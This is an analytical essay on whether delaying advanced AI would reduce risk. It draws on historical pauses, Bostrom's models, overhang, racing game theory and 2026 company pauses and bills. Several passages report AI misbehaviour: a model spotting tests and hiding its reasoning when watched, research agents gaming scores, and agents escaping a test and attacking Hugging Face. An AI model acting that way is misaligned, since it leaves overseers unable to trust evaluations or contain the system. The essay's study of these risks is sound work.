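Nobody has halted advanced AI for long enough to measure that chance, so the best evidence comes from other technologies. In the early 1970s, biologists learned to join DNA from different species and grow it in bacteria. In July 1974, a committee led by Paul Berg of Stanford asked scientists everywhere to postpone two kinds of experiment. One would have given bacteria new toxins or antibiotic resistance, and the other would have given them genes from animal viruses, including tumour-causing viruses.

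The request had no legal force, but scientists appear to have followed it. In February 1975, about 140 of them met at Asilomar in California and agreed to replace the halt with safety rules that were stricter for more dangerous experiments. The US National Institutes of Health issued guidelines in June 1976 and began to relax them within a few years, as experience suggested the risks were lower than people had feared.

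The halt delayed the restricted experiments by less than two years, though the rules were a nuisance for longer. A Harvard team had to take its work on insulin genes to Porton Down, a British laboratory built for germ warfare research, to find strict enough containment. Scientists working with the new company Genentech assembled the human insulin gene chemically, a method the rules treated more leniently. They got bacteria to make human insulin in 1978, and patients had the drug by 1982 despite the rules.

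Like AI experts, the biologists of 1974 raised the alarm about their own work before anyone was harmed. The AI companies' pauses of 2026 also ended in restarts. In one pause, Rodriguez recounts, OpenAI stopped its biggest training run for a few weeks. But the biologists had little money at stake, since Genentech was founded only in 1976. They could also test the danger using weakened bacteria in sealed rooms, and nobody has an equally safe way to test a superintelligence. Recombinant DNA shows that a field can stop and restart within two years when it has clear rules for going ahead, but it provides little evidence about whether an industry worth trillions would agree to stop.

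### Nuclear power in the United States

American utilities retreated from nuclear power without a federal law forcing them to. They ordered about 40 reactors in 1973 alone, but demand for electricity then grew more slowly than they expected, while high interest rates and new safety requirements raised costs. Orders had stopped by the end of 1978, a few months before the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania hardened public opposition. Utilities cancelled more than 100 reactors but finished many others, which still supply nearly a fifth of the country's electricity.

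Federal regulators did not approve construction of another reactor until 2012. The two they approved that year at the Vogtle plant in Georgia began commercial operation in 2023 and 2024, about seven years late and at roughly twice the expected cost. American companies had lost many of the suppliers and skilled workers who knew how to build reactors, and wolajacy fears the same kind of loss for AI.

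The retreat from nuclear power probably led to many deaths. The climate scientists Pushker Kharecha and James Hansen estimated in 2013 that nuclear power had prevented about 1.8 million deaths worldwide since 1971, mostly by replacing fuels that pollute the air. The reactors that American utilities cancelled would have prevented more.

In 1976, California banned new nuclear plants until the federal government had approved a way to dispose of their most dangerous waste permanently. Nearly fifty years later, the condition was still unmet and the ban was still in place. A pause on AI "until it is safe" could also last for decades if nobody defined "safe" or was responsible for making AI safe.

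AI resembles nuclear power in its huge costs, its few suppliers and the large sites that inspectors could find. Restarting AI should be easier, though, because a company can store a trained model and copy it for almost nothing, while every reactor has to be built again. Utilities could also burn coal and gas instead of building reactors, but nothing could replace superintelligence so readily. Other countries kept building reactors after Americans lost interest. France built most of its reactors during the same decades, and China built many later. Demand has now revived in the United States. In 2024, Microsoft agreed to buy power for data centres from a closed reactor at Three Mile Island once its owner had restarted it.

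### Editing human embryos

Scientists and governments halted one use of gene editing in humans and let the rest continue. In December 2015, the organisers of an international summit in Washington declared that it would be irresponsible to start a pregnancy with an edited embryo until the method was safe and society broadly agreed. That month, the US Congress barred the Food and Drug Administration from considering applications to try it. Researchers went on editing embryos in the laboratory, and doctors now treat sickle-cell disease with gene edits that patients do not pass on to their children.

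One scientist, He Jiankui, ignored the consensus. In November 2018, he announced in Hong Kong that he had edited the embryos of twin girls, who had already been born. A Chinese court sentenced him to three years in prison. The halt had failed to prevent the births, but other scientists condemned him and did not openly follow his example. Patients have lost little from the halt so far, because most couples who risk passing on a genetic disease can have their embryos tested and choose one without it.

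Efforts to hold back heritable human genome editing have been extended repeatedly. Congress's ban lasts only as long as the annual spending law that contains it, so members have had to renew it every year. In 2019, a House subcommittee left it out of a draft, and the full committee restored it within weeks. That year, a group of scientists and ethicists called for a worldwide halt of perhaps five years. In 2025, after those five years had passed, three organisations in gene and cell therapy called for a ten-year halt.

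He Jiankui needed only a small team and widely available tools to edit embryos, whereas training frontier AI takes enormous data centres, which would be harder to hide. The ban on embryo editing is also easy to renew because few people lose by it. If Congress had to renew an AI pause every year, its members would hear from companies with hundreds of billions of dollars invested, patients hoping for cures and generals worried about China. That pressure would make a pause hard to start, but also much less likely to last forever.

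## Estimate what extra time would buy

If governments or companies delay advanced AI for a few years, people will go on dying of ordinary causes in the meantime. The delay is worth those deaths only if something improves during it. Most of the calculations so far have assumed that the launch risk falls by a tenth each year, but nobody has measured that figure, and the risk will not fall by itself.

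### What could improve

Researchers would have longer to work on alignment. Carlsmith points out that time matters even if AIs do most of this research, because those AIs also have to make each generation safe before anyone builds the next. Testers could learn more about how dangerous a system is, which would help developers decide whether to launch it even if they can't yet make it safe. Developers could also improve security, making it harder for thieves to copy a model or for a model to escape the computers where they test it.

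Institutions usually need longer. In Axios' *First look* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo and Thomas Larsen of the AI Futures Project propose spreading what might otherwise happen in one year over perhaps a decade. They argue this would soften job losses and give governments time to stop a few companies or countries from gaining too much power.

A delay could also give the public a chance, which it hasn't yet had, to decide whether it wants superintelligence at all. The Statement on Superintelligence, an open letter of October 2025 quoted in *Pause Advocacy*, called for a ban until scientists broadly agree that superintelligence can be safe and there is "strong public buy-in". According to Rodriguez, two-thirds of Americans already think AI is moving too fast, so the public's decision might be a clear refusal.

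The value of extra time depends on how dangerous a launch would be today, and specialists disagree widely about that. Transformer's *No, alignment isn’t solved* reports that David Dalrymple, a programme director at a British government research agency, has lowered his estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction from 40–50 percent to 5–8 percent, even if alignment makes no further progress. Evan Hubinger, who works on AI safety at Anthropic, puts the chance above 10 percent within a decade, according to Hindustan Times' *Making AI safer is not impossible*. If each year of delay cuts the risk by a tenth, a two-year delay removes about 8.5 percentage points from a 45 percent risk, but only about one point from a 6 percent risk.

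### Bostrom's phased model

Bostrom doubts that safety research would progress at a steady rate, so his later models divide the time into two phases. In Phase 1, before AGI exists, safety researchers have only weaker systems to study, and he expects moderate progress. Phase 2 is a deliberate pause between building AGI and fully deploying it.

Once Phase 2 starts, researchers can examine the real system, experiment on it under controlled conditions and use its abilities in their own work. Bostrom expects very rapid progress for some weeks or months, then fairly fast progress for about a year. After researchers have solved the easier problems, he expects progress to return to roughly its rate before Phase 2 for several years and then become very slow.

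In one of his eight scenarios, AGI is five years away. The first three columns below give his inputs, and the last shows how they change a risk that starts at 50 percent.

| Stage | Length | Fall in risk per year | Risk at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before AGI exists | 5 years | 10% | 30% |
| Burst | 0.3 years | 70% | 21% |
| Fast progress | 1 year | 25% | 15% |
| Slower progress | 5 years | 10% | 9% |
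| Very slow progress | No limit | 2% | Still falling |

The best choice in this scenario is to pause for 1.3 years after AGI arrives and then launch at a risk of about 15 percent. The best pause is under four months if the risk starts at 20 percent, and three years if it starts at 80 percent. These results assume a 3 percent discount rate, a life twice as good after the launch, and moderate aversion to risk.

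Bostrom advises reaching AGI quickly and doing any waiting between its arrival and its launch, which he sums up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". In the scenario, the five years before AGI arrives remove only about 40 percent of the risk, while 1.3 years of waiting afterward remove nearly half of what remains. If people could also bring AGI forward, the best launch date would be 11 months before AGI would otherwise have arrived, or about four years from now instead of 6.3. They would accept a risk of about 20 percent instead of 15 to reach the period of rapid risk reduction sooner.

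The case for hurrying to AGI therefore depends on the burst. If there is no burst and the risk falls by 10 percent a year, then with the same preferences, the best launch date in Bostrom's tables is 8.4 years from now, which is 3.4 years after AGI arrives. The risk at launch would be about 21 percent. Reaching AGI early would gain nothing in this case, because a year of waiting would remove the same share of the risk before AGI as after it.

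The best length for the pause also depends on the death rate. If the death rate in the five-year scenario fell to that of healthy young adults when AGI arrived, the best pause at a 50 percent starting risk would grow from 1.3 years to about six. If the death rate doubled, that pause would stay at 1.3 years, but the best pause at an 80 percent starting risk would shrink from three years to 1.3. Bostrom thinks a sudden rise in the death rate is more likely than a sudden fall, because AI just short of AGI could spread biological weapons or provoke a war, while new medicines would take years to reach most patients. But his starting rate of 2.5 percent is over three times today's actual rate, and at the actual rate the best pause at a 50 percent starting risk would be between 1.3 and six years.

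### Act on test results instead of a date

In the models so far, people know the risk and choose a launch date in advance. In Bostrom's testing model, they don't know the risk, which is equally likely to be 1, 5, 20, 50, 80, 95 or 99 percent. Researchers run a new test each time safety work has cut the risk by another fifth. A system's chance of failing a test equals its risk.

The seven possible risks average 50 percent. If the system passes one test, the higher figures become less likely and the average falls to about 20 percent; if it fails, the average rises to about 80 percent. These estimates leave out the safety work between tests. Developers who can learn this much from a test should keep working until the estimated risk is low enough to launch, rather than commit to a date.

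In the five-year scenario, following such a rule lengthens the average pause from 1.5 to 3 years and lowers the average risk at launch from 15.1 to 11.5 percent. In another scenario, where AGI is available immediately, the rule shortens the average pause from 6.3 to 4.2 years and raises the average risk from 15.4 to 16.9 percent, because developers stop holding back systems that keep passing the tests. People do better with tests than without them in both scenarios.

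These tests are crude, since a system with a 20 percent risk would still pass four times in five. Bostrom adds that they are useful only if the people in charge are willing to act on the results.

### Evidence for a late burst

Opponents of a pause sometimes argue that safety researchers have already had one. Before OpenAI released GPT-3, an early large language model, in 2020, researchers had no general-purpose AI to experiment on and worked mainly on theory. These critics think they achieved little. *An AI slowdown is better than a pause*, a LessWrong post, replies that relatively few people have ever worked on alignment theory. It adds that if a pause showed that researchers needed more advanced AI, companies could resume development slowly.

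*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) provides better evidence. The study used Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 to run teams of five AI agents. Each team had up to 48 hours to reduce one known fault in a small model, such as deceiving users, flattering them, or obeying disguised harmful requests. The agents read earlier research, proposed a training method, tried it for about half an hour on a single chip, compared scores and tried again. They reduced all ten faults they worked on. The improvements also held on a test the agents had never seen and in models up to 4.7 times larger.

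For comparison, 28 human researchers spent up to eight hours each devising a method. On all seven faults they attempted, the agents found a better method than the best human one, after about six hours on average. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison was uneven, because each person had one attempt while the agents' result was the best of roughly 150. But the agents cost about $4 an hour and the researchers $150, so being able to afford many attempts is a real advantage.

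Another of their experiments is closer to what Bostrom has in mind. A weaker model, Claude Sonnet 5, spent about 60 hours improving an early version of the stronger Opus 4.8. Its best attempt scored 65 percent on alignment, compared with 72 percent for the version Anthropic released after full alignment training. Safety work could speed up sharply if AI can do this for its successors.

However, the agents worked only on faults that people already knew how to measure. Chen and colleagues warn that some harder faults may appear only when an AI works for days at a time, so each experiment would take much longer. Alignment might then improve more slowly than capability. The researchers also caught the agents cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, mostly by resubmitting the same method in the hope of scoring higher by chance.

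The study is a weaker argument for hurrying to AGI than it may seem, because these agents already exist. If they made risk fall by 25 percent a year before AGI instead of 10, five years of work would cut a 50 percent risk to 12 percent before any pause began, leaving little for a late burst to remove.

### When a model knows it is being tested

The burst would also be less useful if researchers couldn't trust what they saw. Rodriguez reports that OpenAI's model Astra could tell about half the time that it was being tested. When testers told it that someone was reading its chain of thought (the reasoning a model writes as it works), it wrote much less. The testers told OpenAI they couldn't determine whether Astra was safe, and the company released it anyway. If her account is right, both of Bostrom's conditions failed, because the tests gave no clear answer and OpenAI released the model without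 one.

Suppose every system in Bostrom's testing model recognised half of its tests and behaved well whenever it did. A system with an 80 percent risk would then fail only 40 percent of the time. A pass would lower the average risk estimate from 50 percent to about 40 percent, instead of to 20 percent. Developers who didn't know that systems could recognise tests would still estimate 20 percent, about half the true risk.

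Training can make this worse. Paul Christiano, a former head of safety at the US government's main AI agency, warns that models sometimes learn to cheat more cleverly when developers penalise them for cheating. Christiano (2026), in *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, says that nobody can yet count on any of the proposed fixes. Faults that seemed to vanish during the first months of a pause might only have become harder to see. Time spent on interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a model, might help researchers tell hidden faults from fixed ones.

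### Answers that come too late

In *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions* (TIME, October 2026), Geoffrey Irving, chief scientist of the research organisation Resolution, argues more generally against relying on late evidence. He warns that the answers will come too late, and puts the chance that smarter-than-human AI kills everyone at about 50 percent.

Irving explains his reasoning more clearly in an interview with Tom Reed. He thinks companies' alignment plans might work, but that all the evidence for them comes from models that are still worse than people in important ways. A method that works on those models could fail on models that surpass us. He thinks superintelligence could arrive within two or three years, but that it might take 10 to 20. He told 80,000 Hours that the time to slow down is now.

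Bostrom's late pause partly answers this worry, since it would let researchers study the advanced system itself before anyone put it to full use. But they could do so only if the system was safe to study. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke out and attacked another company, Hugging Face. Christiano thinks the incident unfolded much as an attempted AI takeover would, although the agents didn't see people as obstacles or aim for full control.

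Bostrom's models assume that all of the AI risk comes at launch. Suppose keeping the finished system in a laboratory also carries a 5 percent yearly chance of an equally bad catastrophe. In the five-year scenario, the total risk with a 1.3-year pause would rise from 15 to about 21 percent, still below the 30 percent from launching immediately. If the laboratory risk were above about 13 percent a year, the pause would do more harm than good, so security has to improve before AGI arrives.

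The same is true of laws and public consent, because a legislature can't work faster by studying the finished machine, and 1.3 years is a short time to negotiate a treaty. Christiano would probably slow down now, until the world has the security, governance and risk management to stop later when it matters. His advice is compatible with a late pause, but not with rushing towards one.

Yudkowsky doubts that a few years would help at either stage. In an August 2026 debate with Irving, transcribed in gustaf (2026), *Transcript*, he said that neither present human institutions nor anything close to them could align superintelligence. Irving signalled strong disagreement. If Yudkowsky is right, extra time would be useful mainly for changing the method or the people working on alignment.

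### Overhang

An overhang is a stock of better hardware or algorithms that builds up during a pause and allows a sudden jump in AI capability when the pause ends. Bostrom fears that such a jump could be more dangerous than steady progress, partly because people would have missed the chance to learn from the systems in between. In the extreme case, a pause would last until someone could build superintelligence on an ordinary home computer, and governments could no longer control its development.

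Suppose governments halt large training runs for two years while researchers keep making their algorithms three times as efficient each year. (The research group Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the computing needed for a given level of performance was halving about every eight months, which is nearly as fast.) When the halt ends, the same hardware can do 3 × 3 = 9 times as much. If companies also double their stock of chips each year, they will have four times the hardware and can do 4 × 9 = 36 times as much as before the halt.

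| During the two-year halt | Gain from algorithms | Gain from chips | Total jump |
|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithms triple in efficiency each year, no new chips | 9 | 1 | 9 times |
| The same, and the stock of chips doubles each year | 9 | 4 | 36 times |
| Algorithms improve only 1.5 times a year, chips still double | 2.25 | 4 | 9 times |
| Algorithms improve only 1.5 times a year, no new chips | 2.25 | 1 | 2.25 times |

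A halt would probably slow work on algorithms somewhat, because researchers use large training runs to check whether ideas that work on small models also work on big ones.

In 2023, Sam Altman defended building AGI sooner by arguing that an early start would leave less spare computing power, or "overhang", for a sudden advance. Critics pointed out that by early 2024 he was reportedly trying to raise trillions of dollars to expand chip production, which would add to the overhang. His conduct doesn't refute the argument, but it suggests that a company worried about an overhang could buy fewer chips instead of building AGI sooner.

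A better reply is that the halt doesn't put developers ahead of where they would otherwise have been, because without it they would have made the same 36-fold advance, or a larger one, over the same two years. The problem is that the advance comes all at once. Regulators could prevent that by, for instance, limiting each new training run to twice the effective computing of the last and requiring three months of testing after each. A ninefold jump would then take four steps, or a year, and a 36-fold jump would take six steps, or a year and a half.

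An overhang is a more serious objection if the pause might collapse suddenly, because nobody would then enforce the steps. Two years of safety work take four percentage points off a 20 percent risk, so if a sudden jump added more than that, the pause would have left people worse off. This is an argument against halting only training runs. Slowing progress in chips and algorithms too would avoid most of the problem.

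### Signs that a delay is being wasted

By the earlier count of deaths, a year's delay is worthwhile if it lowers the launch risk by about three-quarters of a percentage point. No test could detect a change that small, so people have to rely on indirect evidence.

| Purpose of the delay | A sign of progress | A sign of waste |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment research | Fixes also work on new models and unfamiliar faults | Scores rise only on familiar tests |
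| Testing | One team finds the flaws that another has hidden in a model | Models pass, but testers still can't say whether they are safe |
| Security | Hired attackers fail to steal a model | Models keep breaking out of tests |
| Institutions | A named body can end the delay, on stated evidence | Officials extend the delay without saying what would end it |
| Public consent | Voters or their representatives make a decision | Nobody asks them |

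OpenAI's pause over Astra had mixed results by these standards. Rodriguez says the company used the time to tighten security and run more safety tests. Security may well have improved, but the testers still couldn't tell whether the model was safe.

Bostrom worries that if people pause too early and conclude that it was pointless, they may refuse to pause later, when it would help. Badly designed rules could also keep safety staff busy with paperwork that doesn't reduce the danger.

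A common objection to a pause is that nobody would know when to end it. *An AI slowdown is better than a pause* answers that developers who press on don't know whether the next step is safe either. Its claim that they learn only whether they are still alive goes too far, because developers also learn from each new model how well existing safeguards hold up. Jan Leike, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, says in the Transformer article that his team can improve these safeguards step by step as models advance. Developers learn less from this if the models detect when they are being tested.

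Governments would need time to negotiate a worldwide ban on superintelligence, and slower AI development would give them more of it. Miotti, a campaigner for such a ban, says in *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it* that slowing down would do nothing to reduce the threat. He would be right if companies used the extra years only to build the same system later and governments made no use of them.

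## Check whether rivals can slow down together

A company or government can agree that waiting would make superintelligence safer and still refuse to wait because it expects a rival to carry on. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* describes a common belief among American policymakers and think tanks that whoever reaches something like AGI first wins. Anthropic argues, in two scenarios for the United States and China in 2028, that democracies must lead in AI so that they can shape the rules that govern it. On this view, a careful side that stops gives up its chance to win without making anyone safer.

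### When both sides race

As an example with invented numbers, suppose two sides each choose whether to race or wait. Each values winning alone at 100 points, arriving together at 80, losing at 20 and a catastrophe at 0. If both wait, the risk of catastrophe is 10 percent, so each can expect 72 points (90 percent of 80). In a more dangerous case, racing raises that risk to 40 percent if one side races and 60 percent if both do. In a less dangerous case, it raises the risk to 20 and 30 percent.

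| What the two sides do | Your points if racing is more dangerous | Your points if racing is less dangerous |
|---|---|---|
| Both wait | 72 | 72 |
| You race and the other side waits | 60 | 80 |
| You wait and the other side races | 12 | 16 |
| Both race | 32 | 56 |

In the more dangerous case, each side does best to copy the other. If the other side waits, you get 72 points by waiting and 60 by racing. If it races, you get 32 by racing and 12 by waiting. Game theorists call this an assurance game, because both sides would wait if each were sure the other would. With these numbers, waiting is the better choice if you are more than about 63 percent sure that the other side will wait.

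In the less dangerous case, each side does better by racing, whatever the other does. So both race and get 56 points each, though both could have had 72 by waiting. This is the prisoner's dilemma, and trust doesn't solve it, because even a side that is certain its rival will wait gains by racing.

People who say that a rival will build superintelligence anyway usually have the prisoner's dilemma in mind. Whether the rivals are in one depends on how dangerous racing is and how much each outcome is worth. With the points above, a side has no reason to race against a patient rival once racing alone carries a risk of more than 28 percent. Someone who thinks the winner takes everything might value arriving together at 50 and losing at zero, and would then be tempted to race up to a risk of 55 percent. But if losing were worth 60 points instead of 20, a side in the more dangerous case should wait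 even against a rival that races, because losing would bring 36 points and a two-sided race only 32.

A country that is racing might gladly stop if it could trust an agreement. In the assurance game, a side races when it expects others to, so its rival may wrongly conclude that it would race no matter what.

### Why companies and countries differ

A government can change the payoffs for companies under its control. In the less dangerous case, racing against a patient rival gains 8 points, so a penalty of more than 8 points removes the incentive to do it. Without a law, restraint gets harder as the number of companies grows. If a company has five rivals and each is independently 90 percent likely to wait, the chance that all five do is only 59 percent. If one defector is enough to start the race, that is too low to justify waiting, even in the more dangerous case. Competition law also restricts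 agreements between rivals, and Amodei says that some useful kinds of coordination are legally challenging and will need government support.

No government stands above the United States and China, so each would have to detect the other's cheating itself. Suppose that in the less dangerous case they have agreed to wait, and that either would start racing as soon as it caught the other cheating. A country that cheats gets 80 points if the other doesn't notice in time and 56 if it does. Keeping the agreement is worth 72, so cheating has a lower expected payoff if the chance of detection is above one in three.

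Inspectors could reach that level without being especially good. If a secret project takes a year and they have a 10 percent chance of discovering it each month, they have a 72 percent chance of finding it before it finishes. At 3 percent a month, the chance falls to 31 percent, which is not quite enough.

### What the companies did in 2026

According to MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI*, OpenAI later acknowledged that the agents behind July's attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, had also accessed four other services. Anthropic and Meta both admitted that their models had broken into other organisations' systems. Amodei wrote that every leading company should act as if the Hugging Face incident had happened to it. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm of agents could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network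 of hijacked computers.

Evidence of this kind matters to the rivalry argument because it can turn a prisoner's dilemma into an assurance game, in which each rival prefers to slow down if it trusts the others to do the same. Many people inside the companies already wanted that assurance. According to IFP, a Washington think tank, more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government in the "Pacing the Frontier" letter, also from July, to build the capacity to pace automated AI research through international coordination.

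The companies then paused several parts of their work. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) gives the dates of the company's August pause, and the Associated Press and the Press Trust of India reported another in September. Anthropic described its pause in a post on alignment and security.

| Announced in 2026 | Company | What it stopped | What continued or restarted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 August | OpenAI | Reinforcement learning for models close to release, for two weeks; it also held back its largest planned run | The large run went ahead on 28 August |
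| 31 August | Anthropic | External tests of its models' hacking skills, and riskier kinds of reinforcement learning for several weeks | Less risky training |
| Late September | OpenAI | Other training, testing and tool use with its most capable models | OpenAI gave no date, only a promise to wait for better safeguards |
| 30 November | Anthropic | Pretraining of its next model, moved from November to January 2027 | Small-scale research |

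Between these pauses, on 12 September, Amodei published his three-step plan. Companies would first give outside evaluators the kind of access employees have, so that the evaluators could verify the companies' promises. Companies in democracies would then agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, with help from their governments. The United States and its allies would also try to reach an understanding with authoritarian governments. Anthropic committed to giving evaluators this access without waiting for anyone else.

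The news agency ANI reported that Altman agreed that frontier AI development needed pacing and promised to match the commitment on evaluators, and that Musk wrote "Dario is right". According to ETV Bharat, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta implied that the industry didn't need to slow down together and pointed out that Meta had delayed one of its own models over safety concerns. Trump rejected a slowdown.

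Six researchers from the evaluation group METR had begun working with Anthropic's new models by mid-October, according to Punto Informatico's *Anthropic Slows Model Development and Asks for a Law* (2026). In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Zvi Mowshowitz welcomes the evaluators but says the companies have not given them the full access they promised, partly to protect trade secrets. A rival deciding whether to trust Anthropic or OpenAI would want to know what the evaluators are not allowed to see.

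Anthropic's November delay was the clearest case of a company giving up time for safety. *Anthropic Delays Pretraining of Its Next AI Model by Six Weeks or More* (Mynavi News, 2026) reports that the company had already moved dozens of technical staff to safety and related work and was moving more than 100 others. *Skynet With A Press Office* (Freedom Bunker, 2026), which is hostile to Amodei's proposals, quotes him calling the delay "very substantial" in a race where American laboratories are rarely more than a few months apart. Anthropic had gone public earlier that month, and *AI* (Parekh, 2026) reports that its shares rose about 8 percent in early trading on the day of the announcement. One morning's trading is weak evidence, but it suggests that investors did not see a six-week delay as a disaster.

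Other companies did not stop. Google released four models in its Gemini 4 series between mid-October and 18 November. Actualno's *Fear of Losing Control* (2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic also kept releasing frontier models. Both argued that they had promised to moderate their pace, not to halt. The companies' leaders often talked like players in an assurance game, who would slow down if the others did. Their releases show that none yet trusted the others enough to give up much.

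### A speed limit on self-improvement

Amodei also wants a law to slow recursive self-improvement. When a company finished a model much more capable than the last, it would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using it to make the next generation more capable. Anthropic is trying a 14-day wait, during which researchers may still use the model for safety work.

A wait of this kind slows development more as AI does more of the research. If a company takes six months to build each new model, a 90-day wait would stretch that to nine months and cut the pace by a third. Anthropic's 14-day wait would cut it by about 7 percent. If AI helped the company build a model in one month, the 90-day wait would stretch that to four months and cut the pace by three-quarters.

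Progress could still be very fast, since a company could produce three generations a year under the strictest version of the proposed waiting periods. It could also keep using its previous model for research during the wait, so the real slowdown would be smaller. In Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*, Andrew Yoon of the safety group CivAI calls the proposed periods "too fast". In the same article, Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI says he agrees with many of Amodei's proposals but doubts that Anthropic will fight for them. He says the company's lobbyists have promoted only one federal bill, an industry draft that would have overridden some state laws and made it hard for the government to block dangerous models.

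Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield, researchers at the AI Futures Project, have a more basic objection to approving models one at a time. They argue that nobody can reliably tell how dangerous a model will be, so official approval might only make continued risk-taking look respectable. The objection applies to any plan that relies on safety tests, including Bostrom's late pause. A waiting period would still slow development, because it does not depend on a test result.

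### What governments did

On 29 September, Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to the Associated Press, it covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a committee of each company's board. None of these limits how fast a company may develop AI, and the accord is voluntary. The accord may still help later, because a company that already has an auditor could more easily prove it was keeping to a limit.

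A few days earlier, Trump and President Xi Jinping had agreed to start a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", which the White House said would meet by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). China called dialogue with the United States an "important pathway" for advancing AI (The Express Tribune, 2026, *China says dialogue with US 'important pathway' for advancing AI*). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent later said the talks aimed to prevent misunderstandings, share good practice in testing models, keep human judgment in control, and set up a direct channel for warnings about serious incidents. He expected to advance the talks in Shenzhen (Mint, *Trump's Treasury Secretary*).

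That list doesn't mention pacing. In *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier*, the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, had urged both governments to discuss it. IFP likewise recommends using the dialogue to write joint guidelines for rapid AI progress and prepare ways to verify them. A warning channel is a modest start, but two governments that tell each other about accidents would at least have some of the same evidence of danger.

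Some members of Congress want to go much further. Senator Bernie Sanders introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on 23 September, and Representative Greg Casar introduced the House version a day later. The bill would permanently ban AI that surpasses people in most fields or could destroy or disempower humanity. It would also pause work on any system that took at least 10²⁵ calculations to train, until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had written safety rules. Offenders could go to prison for up to 20 years. Companies could face a "corporate death penalty", according to ExecutiveGov's *Sanders, Casar Propose Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*.

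The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban* describes a pause that would bar companies from training, modifying or fine-tuning the systems it covers. Taken literally, this would stop some of the safety work that a pause is supposed to make time for, because researchers fix most faults in a model by training it further. They could still study a dangerous system, but they could not test a fix. An exemption for safety training would help, though inspectors would have to distinguish that training from training that makes a model more capable.

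Representative Ro Khanna planned a narrower bill, the Human Control Over AI Act, to ban self-improving AI until federal safeguards exist. Stan (2026), in *'Civilizational extinction risk'*, says it would carry criminal penalties. The Los Angeles Times, in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026), considered the Sanders bill unlikely to pass a Republican Congress. Democrats won control in November and take over in January 2027, which improves the chances of some AI law, but Trump can veto it, and overriding a veto requires two-thirds of both houses.

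### Four ways to delay

The proposals differ most in who would have to act and how long the delay could last.

| Way to delay | Who acts | How long it can last | How others check it | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A leader spends its lead | One company or country | A few months for a US company; 6 to 12 for the United States | Evaluators inside the company; nobody has to inspect the rival | The lead is smaller than it looked, or someone steals the model |
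| A national moratorium | Congress | As long as the law stands, though China might catch up within a year | Federal inspectors, backed by prison sentences | China takes the lead, or the new department never finishes its rules |
| Plan A | The United States and China | About ten years | A joint regulatory regime with checks on cheating | They never agree, or one side breaks out |
| The Yudkowsky–Soares treaty | All the main powers | No end date | Monitoring of chips and limits on research | A major power refuses, or the ban outlasts its purpose |

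Freedom Bunker gives Amodei's estimate that American laboratories are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. A nine-month lead gives the leader time for about nine months of extra safety work, whether it stops development for nine months or halves the speed of development for 18. If safety work removes a tenth of the risk each year, those nine months would lower a 50 percent risk to about 46 percent. The leader will then have used up its lead, so it would do best to use it when safety work is most productive.

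A government can extend its lead by slowing its rival. Amodei wants the United States to keep restricting exports of AI chips to China while it seeks cooperation on safety. Mowshowitz agrees that there are other ways to restrain China and thinks the American lead is larger than Amodei says. But China may see chip restrictions as evidence that the United States is racing, which would make China less willing to wait. The restrictions also give China a reason to bargain, because the United States could agree to relax them in return for inspections.

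A national moratorium would end the race between American companies but not the race with China. If China carried on, Congress would have to lift the moratorium within about a year or accept losing the lead. The Sanders bill would require the government to seek international agreements. A country that had already stopped its own companies might persuade others more easily, but it would have less to offer in return for their restraint.

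In July, the AI Futures Project published its alternative, *AI 2040*, a scenario it recommends but does not predict. In it, the United States and China delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. They make a verified deal to ban runaway self-improvement and spend the next decade on alignment and on spreading power more widely, as *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* describes. The economy still grows extremely fast, and by the mid-2030s only 8 percent of Americans have paid work. Ten years of safety progress at the usual rate would lower a 50 percent risk to about 17 percent.

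Semafor's columnist thinks Plan A reads a bit like a fairy tale in which world leaders suddenly set aside politics and greed. The two governments did nothing close to that in 2026. But an unreliable agreement can still be useful. If Plan A had a 10 percent chance of collapsing each year, it would have only about a one-in-three chance of lasting the full decade, but it would last almost six years on average, far longer than any lead. The damage from a collapse would depend on the overhang by then.

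Yudkowsky and Soares want a worldwide ban on advanced AI, on the computing infrastructure for it and on research into better algorithms. They would put even small groups of powerful chips under international monitoring, and they accept that governments might have to destroy a data centre that violated the ban. This would delay AI the longest and require the most agreement. For people who think any superintelligence built with present methods would kill everyone, a ten-year deal that ends with a superintelligence being built is no use unless the methods change.

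### How a pause can backfire

Bostrom lists many ways a pause, or a campaign for one, could do harm. One is that the work would continue underground or in less scrupulous countries. This is a serious problem for a company or country that stops alone. An agreement between the United States and China would remove the two most likely destinations, and any other country would need large numbers of chips from a supply chain that the two could restrict together.

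Bostrom also fears an exemption for national security. Civilian companies would stop while military laboratories continued, with less public oversight, more interest in destructive uses and perhaps less competent alignment work. A small group could use the results to seize power. Generals would ask for such an exemption, and a national law could easily include it. It would be harder to include in an agreement with China, because each government would suspect the other's military first.

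Countries have accepted limits on their weapons before. In June, Anthropic suggested a coordinated pause and cited agreements on intermediate-range nuclear missiles as a loose model, according to Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced*. Under a 1987 treaty, the United States and the Soviet Union destroyed nearly 2,700 missiles and let each other's inspectors into their bases. The United States withdrew in 2019, after accusing Russia of deploying a missile the treaty banned.

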